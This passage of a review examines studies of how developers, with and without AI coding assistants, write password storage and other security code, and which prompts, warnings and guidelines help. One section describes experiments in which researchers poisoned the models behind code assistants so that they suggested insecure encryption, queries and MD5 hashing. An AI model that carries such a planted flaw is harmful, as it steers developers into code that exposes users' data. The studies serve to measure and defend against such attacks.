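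Naiakshina and colleagues acknowledge that the students' explanations may not be accurate. Some students may have claimed to know about hashing to avoid embarrassment, and others may have claimed ignorance to avoid explaining why they had not used it. But the 2017 interviews provide some independent evidence. Five students had used Spring, a framework with built-in password protection, without being asked for security. All five could explain hashing properly, but none had used it. Another student, who had been asked for security, couldn't explain hashing but scored six points out of seven because Spring provided the protection.

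In a pilot for the 2017 study, some students were able to protect the stored passwords but went back to their code to do so only after reaching the questions about password storage in the final survey.

Participants in the studies by Perry and colleagues, Mousavi and colleagues, and Jost and colleagues knew that security mattered, so not being asked for secure code is a weak explanation for the insecure code in those studies. It is a better explanation in *From Preventive to Reactive*, where the engineers' instructions did not mention security.

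Instructions still seem to matter when programmers have an AI assistant. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, a study of password storage with AI assistants, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report that developers put convenience before security, but that explicit security instructions could steer them towards secure results.

### Real clients and higher pay

Twenty-eight of the 40 students had failed to store passwords securely, and 15 of those said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. To test this claim, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They made a website for the company and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration code for a sports photo-sharing site. They randomly varied whether the job description asked for secure password storage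 and whether the pay was €100 or €200.

One freelancer suspected that the job was part of a study, so the researchers left him out of the main comparison. A year later, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the experiment but openly advertised it as research (*Replication*, 2020). The table shows how many participants in each experiment submitted a secure solution. In the first two experiments, a solution counted as secure if it at least hashed the passwords. For the job that freelancers believed was real, the table counts their first submissions.

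| Participants | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew it was a study | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought it was a real job | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 15 of 22 | 5 of 21 |

Freelancers who thought real people would use their code did little better than the students, and the difference could be due to chance. Low stakes in the laboratory therefore probably don't explain most of the students' failures. But the stakes may also have been low for the freelancers, because someone on a small contract may never hear from the client again and would lose little if the passwords leaked. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add the protection.

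Danilova and colleagues conclude that hiding the study's purpose from the freelancers had no large effect on this task, though they call the result "only one data point". A moderate effect remains possible, because each group had only about 21 people. Among freelancers not asked for security, the results are compatible with anything from open recruitment lowering the share of secure submissions by about 20 percentage points to raising it by about 30. In the replication, freelancers also applied for the job instead of being approached, and some worked with Spring, which makes secure storage easier. Either change could have hidden an effect of the deception.

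The team also tested developers employed by companies, who knew they were in a study. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that these developers chose stronger protection than the students or freelancers, but that their behaviour also varied when nobody had asked them for security. The choice of participants can therefore change how much code fails without removing the effect of asking for security.

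The team found that instructions had a similar effect when 44 freelancers reviewed insecure password code instead of writing their own. A programmer checking an assistant's output is in much the same position.

Higher pay may have helped. Eleven of the 22 freelancers offered €200 submitted a secure first version, compared with six of the 20 offered €100, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). Pay also affected who took the job. When the description asked for security, 14 of 20 freelancers accepted the job at €200, but only 11 of 31 accepted it at €100. Some of those who refused may have known how much work secure storage takes. If so, the lower-paid group might have contained fewer knowledgeable people, which would partly explain its results.

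### Programmers who did not know how

A control group shows how many people would probably have failed without an assistant. No program by the Java developers was fully secure, with or without Copilot, and in the Codex study at most half of the control group gave a secure answer on each task. Suppose that 80% of programmers fail with an assistant and 50% fail without one. If they were randomly assigned, the assistant accounts for about 30 percentage points of the failure rate. But the researchers can't tell which individuals failed because of it, so they can't interview only the people who trusted it too much.

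The study of freelancers who thought the job was real also tested individuals directly. Whenever a freelancer submitted plain-text passwords, the researchers replied as the client, pointed this out and asked whether the freelancer could also store them securely. Eighteen people received this message, most of whom had not been asked for security in the job description. The paper's list of submissions shows what they did next:

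- Four added strong protection, scoring six of the seven possible points.
- Eight used a hash but scored only one or two points, because the method was outdated or they left out the salt.
- Six used a method that does not protect passwords. Three chose Base64, which rewrites data in ordinary characters and which anyone can reverse. The other three used encryption that anyone with the key can undo.

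The four freelancers with strong solutions could have protected the passwords from the beginning, so inability does not explain their first submissions. Missing knowledge is a much better explanation for the six whose repairs did not work. One of them, working without an assistant, was overconfident about Base64, saying "It is very tough to decrypt".

The freelancers could look things up after receiving the message, and they took a median of about three hours to respond. The result therefore reflects what they could find out as well as what they remembered. It is a good test of whether they could have found the fault, since programmers with an assistant can usually look things up too.

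The effect of asking for security also depends on the standard used to judge it. Naiakshina and colleagues counted a first submission as secure if it used any hash, even MD5 without a salt. By that standard, the instruction in the job description had a clear effect, with 13 of 21 submissions secure when it was included and four of 21 when it wasn't. Under a stricter standard, a score of at least six, which the researchers had treated as good practice in 2017, the figures are five of 21 and two of 21. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.4 for that difference. The instruction clearly led more freelancers to try to write secure code, but the study doesn't show that it led more of them to meet the stricter standard.

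Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) found similar gaps in knowledge in a larger online study, *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*. They asked 138 developers to write code or a rough outline for storing a password. Only 38% hashed it and 14% used a salt. Two developers reached the six points out of seven that indicate good practice, although many said they were confident in their approach. Asking developers to write a plan first raised the average score from 0.47 to 1.03, a significant but small improvement.

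The study appeared before AI assistants were in wide use, so trust in AI is unlikely to explain these developers' confidence.

### Flaws planted in the assistant's suggestions

Before running their planted-flaw study, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people online, about 90% of them students. About half (50.8%) said they often or always trusted suggestions from completion tools, but only 12.2% said the same of tools that generate code from a written description. Most explained their trust or distrust in terms of whether the code worked, and only three people gave security as a reason for distrust. In a follow-up, 91.9% of respondents had not heard of poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts a model's training data so that it produces harmful output.

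The laboratory study had 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a completion tool, ten used a generation tool and ten had no AI tool. Four people in each group worked mainly in cybersecurity. The participants had to encrypt personal data, retrieve records from a database and run a system command that looks up a website's address. The researchers had trained the model behind both tools to offer insecure code for these tasks, without telling the participants.

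The researchers then checked each program for four flaws. The table shows how many developers' programs had each flaw and, in brackets, how many of those developers got it from the planted code. One developer without a tool failed the encryption task.

| Flaw | No tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption method | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
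| Database query open to attack | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| System command open to attack | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

Oh and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the three groups (p < 0.0005). Their test overstates the certainty because it treats all 118 results as independent, although they come from only 30 people. But the difference is also clear when each person is counted once. Users of the generation tool averaged 3.4 of the four flaws, compared with 1.8 for the nine developers who completed every task without a tool.

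The database results show why a planted-flaw study needs a control group. Nine of the ten developers with the generation tool accepted the planted query, and nine of the ten without a tool made the same kind of mistake in their own work. The tool probably made no difference to how many programs were insecure, but without the control group, its users would have seemed to trust it far too much.

For the weak encryption method, the tool almost certainly made a difference. Eight of ten developers with the generation tool had this flaw, compared with one of nine without a tool (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.005). But the developers without a tool did not necessarily know more about encryption. Most searched the web, and four of them used the same page, which happened to have a secure example. In the system-command task, eight wrote safe code because they used a function that is safe by default, without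 considering the setting that would have made it unsafe. The one developer in this group credited with a safe database query said he had made it secure unintentionally while removing errors.

Developers in both groups seem to have kept whatever code they found that worked, and the generation tool mainly changed where they found it. Ordinary submission studies can't show this clearly because the researchers don't control what the assistant offers. Developers accepted code from web pages in much the same way, which weakens the idea that people accepted the flaws because an AI wrote the code.

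Habit also explains why the completion tool did less damage. Most of its users began by searching the web. When they pasted a complete example into their program, the tool had nothing to complete, so it didn't suggest flawed code. Others ignored the suggestions while typing out an example they had just read. These users avoided many of the planted flaws without having to recognize them.

The survey gives another reason to doubt that trust explains acceptance. Respondents said they trusted completion tools more than generation tools, yet the laboratory participants accepted far more planted code from the generation tool. The two samples were different, but the 24 professional developers in the survey also trusted completion tools more. Eighteen of them trusted completion tools often or always, and three trusted generation tools often. Acceptance may depend more on how a tool fits into someone's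 work than on how much they say they trust it.

Three developers' sessions show how differently people can arrive at the same score:

- Participant C8, a security specialist with the completion tool, first chose a safe encryption method. The program then failed for an unrelated reason, and he accepted the tool's weaker method while trying to fix it. He also accepted its unsafe key because he believed it would have the right length. This is the clearest case of misplaced trust in the study, but he also said that he was too rushed to make the code secure.
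- Participant G7, another specialist, tried to create a safe key for the encryption task. His attempt produced errors and time was short, so he accepted the key from the generation tool. The table counts this as an accepted flaw, although he had evidently understood the problem.
- Participant G10, also a specialist, rejected the generation tool's code in two tasks because he was not sure that it would work. His distrust had little to do with security, but it kept him from accepting a weak encryption method and an unsafe command.

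The specialists' knowledge was not enough to prevent insecure code. None of the eight who had a tool used a safe encryption key, even though the task explicitly asked for secure storage. In interviews, most knew about the general security issues, but many were unfamiliar with good encryption practice and said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. The sample is too small to compare specialists with other developers reliably.

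The study lacks two comparisons that would help isolate trust in AI. One group could use an assistant that offered sound code, which would show whether people were accepting everything or were specifically bad at noticing flaws. Another group could receive the same flawed code labeled as an example from a colleague or a website. If people accepted the code more often when it was labeled as AI-written, the label must have caused the difference.

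The eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues came close to such a test. Knowing that Copilot had written the code helped participants repair it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people trusted code more because an AI wrote it. But these participants were looking for bugs, and people may react differently when they are just trying to finish a program.

### Concealment and debriefing

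In their 2022 review, Naiakshina and colleagues distinguish between hiding the researchers' interest in security and hiding the study itself. The experiments with students only had to hide the interest in security, since a student who knows that researchers will inspect the password storage has effectively been asked to make it secure. The experiment with the fake start-up also had to hide the study itself. Oh and colleagues told participants that they were in a study but hid that their tools were compromised.

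Each kind of concealment limits what participants can agree to in advance. The freelancers hired by the fake start-up could not consent to a study they did not know about, so the researchers told them after they had finished and been paid. They offered the freelancers the chance to withdraw, but nobody did. They also raised everyone's pay to €200 at that point, because it would have been unfair to pay half the group less for the same work. Open recruitment worked about as well, and if that holds for other tasks, researchers could avoid this kind of deception.

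A compromised assistant can also harm people outside the study. Oh and colleagues published their tool in a popular code editor's public marketplace to make it realistic. They attached a warning and ran the model only during the laboratory sessions, so nobody else would receive its insecure code.

Debriefing participants too early can spoil the evidence, because even a question about security may reveal the study's purpose, as it did for the students who went back and fixed their code. In the main experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues still let students do this but logged when it happened. Other researchers could collect the code before asking about security. They should also record how secure participants think the code is before revealing any flaw, since someone who has just learned of a mistake may not remember how confident they were.

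Explanations that participants give after the reveal need particular caution. Thirty freelancers said they store passwords securely even without being told to, but 14 of them had just submitted an insecure first version. Participants may also resent the test. Some students felt the researchers had judged them unfairly and said they would have added security if asked. The researchers assured them that they were not at fault, and most students said they had learned a lot.

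In a planted-flaw study, participants also need to see the flaw and how to repair it. Otherwise, they may reuse the insecure code in their own work, having just watched it run without errors.

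## Prompts, warnings and aids tested against the hidden score

A reminder to store passwords securely doesn't explain how to do it. If it leads a programmer to fix their code, they must already have known how or been able to find out from the web or the AI assistant. A guideline supplies that knowledge, and a warning draws attention to code that may be faulty. Testing which of these aids helps can therefore show why the code was insecure, as long as researchers score the code instead of asking people whether they liked the aid.

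### Reminders after the first submission

In the first half of 2024, Yardim and colleagues tested a reminder to store passwords securely. They hired 80 freelancers to write the registration code from the earlier password studies and randomly divided them into four groups of 20. The first group received no extra instruction, the second was told to use an AI tool, the third to store passwords securely, and the fourth to do both. The first and third groups could also use tools such as ChatGPT if they wanted. If someone submitted code that stored passwords without protection, the researchers asked for secure storage and allowed a second attempt.

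They scored the code on the same seven-point scale as before, on which six points indicates good practice. Nobody scored seven. The paper's list of submissions gives these counts:

| Extra instruction | Used AI | Six points at first | Six points at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Use AI | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
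| Both | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Forty-one people received the reminder, and 19 of them then reached six points. Those 19 could have found a good solution from the start, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their first submissions. Another 14 improved but still scored below six, including eight who left out the salt.

The remaining eight stayed at zero. Six of them declined to change their code because they thought the passwords were already safe, but all six had used Base64, an easily reversed encoding that had also misled freelancers in 2019. The other two submitted new code that also used Base64. Most of the eight showed overconfidence by holding on to a false belief after a client had questioned it. But only two of the eight had used an AI tool, so trust in AI can't explain most of these failures.

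Yardim and colleagues conclude that using AI improved security when developers also had a security instruction. In the group told to use AI and given the security instruction, the 13 people who used AI did much better than the seven who did not. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, and six of them also submitted unprotected passwords at first, so they may have read the task carelessly.

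Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer. Of the 40 people told to use AI, 28 did, compared with 18 of the other 40. Seventeen of those told to use it finished with six points, compared with 25 of the others. The difference in scores could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.12), so it is not good evidence that AI did harm, but it also doesn't support the claim that AI helped.

A smaller laboratory study in the same paper, with 21 students in 2023, shows how ChatGPT's security advice can go unused. One student asked about password validation and adopted all of ChatGPT's suggestions for making the program work except bcrypt, a deliberately slow hashing method designed for passwords. Another student, who had been told to store passwords securely, tried to use bcrypt on ChatGPT's advice but had trouble installing it. After the student said that adding libraries was impossible,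 ChatGPT gave a faster method without a salt, which scored two points. A reminder would probably have helped the first student more than the second, who already knew that security mattered and needed help with the installation.

### Asking Copilot to review the code

When a developer with an assistant fixes their code after a reminder, the score doesn't show whether the developer or the assistant supplied the knowledge. Mousavi and colleagues tested the assistant without the developer. After their experiment, they reopened the 38 saved Copilot chat sessions and added one request to each: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices".

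In the encrypted-connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 programs that allowed an outdated protocol, and the one program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases, which fits 8 of 19 programs. In 45% of the others, which fits 5 of 11, it recommended the check without writing it. More than half of the programs that lacked the check would therefore still have accepted an attacker's server after the review.

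The Gmail programs improved less:

- **Application secrets.** Copilot advised against keeping the application's own login secret in the program or an ordinary file. It could not correct this because the developers had already put the secret there.
- **Access tokens.** Some programs stored the tokens that give access to a user's mailbox without encryption. Copilot suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which would not stop an attacker with full control of the computer.
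- **The login process.** Copilot did not mention the missing PKCE safeguard. It also overlooked the missing "state" value, a random number that lets a program check that a login response belongs to the request it sent.

Copilot evidently could have fixed the outdated protocol, but the developers had not used it to do so. Even a request for a security review did not produce the missing PKCE safeguard, so it is less clear that Copilot could have supplied it. Asking about PKCE by name might have worked, but a developer who knew to ask would need the review less.

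The researchers typed the request themselves, so the result doesn't show what developers would do. Participant C9 had already received a similar review and left the code unchanged. Where Copilot gave advice instead of a correction, the outcome would have depended on the developer. The paper doesn't report whether the revised programs still worked. Since the researchers didn't try a general request to improve the code, some of the benefit may have come from giving Copilot a second attempt.

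Older assistants could also correct many of their own mistakes when asked. *You still have to study* (2024) reports that up to 65% of the code from one assistant was insecure at first. ChatGPT usually made the desired improvements when the researchers simply told it to make the code secure. This study had no participants either. It concludes that people still need security expertise to get secure code from these tools.

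### Security instructions for coding agents

If developers rarely ask for security, a company could automatically add the request to every prompt. Some engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* had written their own security templates for prompts. The researchers describe such habits as effective but did not compare code written with and without them.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) compared applications that coding agents built with and without security instructions. It had no human participants. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each worked from 100 descriptions of web applications, ranging from a page that greets its visitor to systems with several kinds of user. Each agent built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords, checking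 all input and blocking forged requests. A fixed set of automatic tools then scanned all 400 applications.

| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Serious findings in the agents' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| Serious findings in dependencies, total | 198 | 344 |

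After adjusting for application type, Andročec estimates that the paragraph reduced the number of findings by 35% (95% confidence interval: 29% to 40%). The effect was about the same for both agents. It seemed weaker for the more complex applications, but the data do not establish this.

The increase in the last row comes from dependencies, which are other people's software that an application installs. The average application declared about three direct dependencies without the paragraph and more than six with it, because the agents installed packages to meet the security requirements. They sometimes added unnecessary features. Among JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 included a login or session package with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it.

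The agents installed more packages, but the packages were no worse on average, since the number of serious findings per dependency did not rise. Many of the extra findings came from three packages, including a version of bcrypt, that need additional software to build. The 12 JavaScript applications that used only alternatives without this requirement had no serious findings in their dependencies, while the 67 that used at least one of the three packages had an average of 5.1. Andročec suggests naming suitable packages in the prompt, but this comparison was not randomized because the agents chose the packages themselves.

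The overall reduction of a third is less impressive than it appears because the paragraph told the agents some of what would be checked. About half of all findings came from a scan that mainly detects missing browser protections and similar settings. The paragraph included explicit instructions to use "appropriate security headers" and secure cookie settings, both of which the scan checks for. An agent could follow those instructions and still let one user read another's private data. Lunghi and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave models warnings from analysers.

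The fall from 103 to 54 serious findings in the agents' own code is better evidence of a real improvement, but these are scanner reports, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of them. Andročec also points out that the security paragraph made the prompt longer and led the agents to build more. Without a comparison paragraph of the same length on another subject, we can't tell whether the security wording caused the whole effect.

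Earlier results were mixed. Andročec cites the BaxBench benchmark, in which a general security reminder helped models that reason before answering but not others. In SusVibes, a set of 186 requests to add features to existing projects, hints about possible vulnerabilities did not solve the problem, and only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure. The difference may arise because an agent building a new application chooses all of its settings, whereas an existing project already has most of them. Developers who use agents to maintain old software may therefore not get the same benefit from a standard paragraph about security.

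### Warnings about bad advice

The assistants in these experiments could often give sound advice when asked. In their 2025 planted-flaw study, Naiakshina and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice. They gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task under four conditions. In three of these, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5, an old hashing method so fast that an attacker with a stolen database can try enormous numbers of passwords.

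The researchers tested prompts about security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password guidelines from OWASP, a web security organisation, and NIST, the American standards agency. All three improved awareness of security, but awareness is not a hidden score, and someone can become more aware of a risk without writing better code. *From Preventive to Reactive* says in summary that the prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure suggestions.

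Of the developers notified about insecure AI recommendations, 32% still accepted a weak implementation, mistakenly considering it secure. Many of them were confident in their choice.

The developers who failed may have wrongly trusted the assistant over the warning, or they may not have known enough about password storage to realize that the warning applied to their code. A warning that AI suggestions can be insecure is of little use to someone who thinks MD5 is secure. Forgetting about security is a less likely explanation because the developers had just been notified about it, and so is indifference because they believed their code was secure.

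Researchers could separate these explanations by giving half the developers a warning that names the fault and a safe replacement, such as "MD5 is too fast for passwords; use bcrypt". If nearly all of them switched, the unwarned developers who kept MD5 probably lacked that knowledge. If many of the warned developers still kept MD5, trust in the assistant would be a more likely reason, although some might have had trouble installing bcrypt. The experiment would need more people than this study, which averaged 19 per condition and could detect only large differences between kinds of help.

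A warning can also reduce wrong acceptances without improving judgment. The programmer in the earlier invented example judged 60 correct programs and 40 faulty ones. Suppose one warning makes her suspicious of all code, so she rejects half the programs she would otherwise have accepted. Another helps her find faults without changing how she judges correct code.

| | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
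|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 54 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 10% | 50% |
| General suspicion | 27 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 55% | 25% |
| Better fault-finding | 54 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 10% | 25% |

Both warnings halve the number of incorrect programs the programmer accepts. The first also makes her reject 27 more correct programs, and she could have got the same result by flipping a coin to decide whether to keep each program she meant to accept. The two warnings would look equally good in a planted-flaw study where every suggestion is bad, because there would be no correct programs to reject. None of the experiments on prompts and warnings described here reports how many correct programs participants rejected.

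For passwords, rejecting a good suggestion may waste only a few minutes, because safe alternatives are easy to find. It creates more work when an agent has written a large change that someone would have to replace. People may also start to ignore a warning that is often wrong. In the planted-flaw study, the researchers knew that the assistant's recommendation was insecure, so a warning about it was justified. But ordinary tools raise many false alarms, as Semgrep did in Firouzi and Ghafari's test. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites research by Johnson and colleagues, who found that static analysers fail partly because developers misinterpret the warnings or can't tell how serious they are.

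A warning system could also do harm when it misses a fault. A developer used to seeing warnings on bad code may take the absence of one as a sign that the code is safe, and check it less carefully than they would without the tool. To measure this, researchers would have to include faulty programs that receive no warning and compare how often people accept them with and without the warning system.
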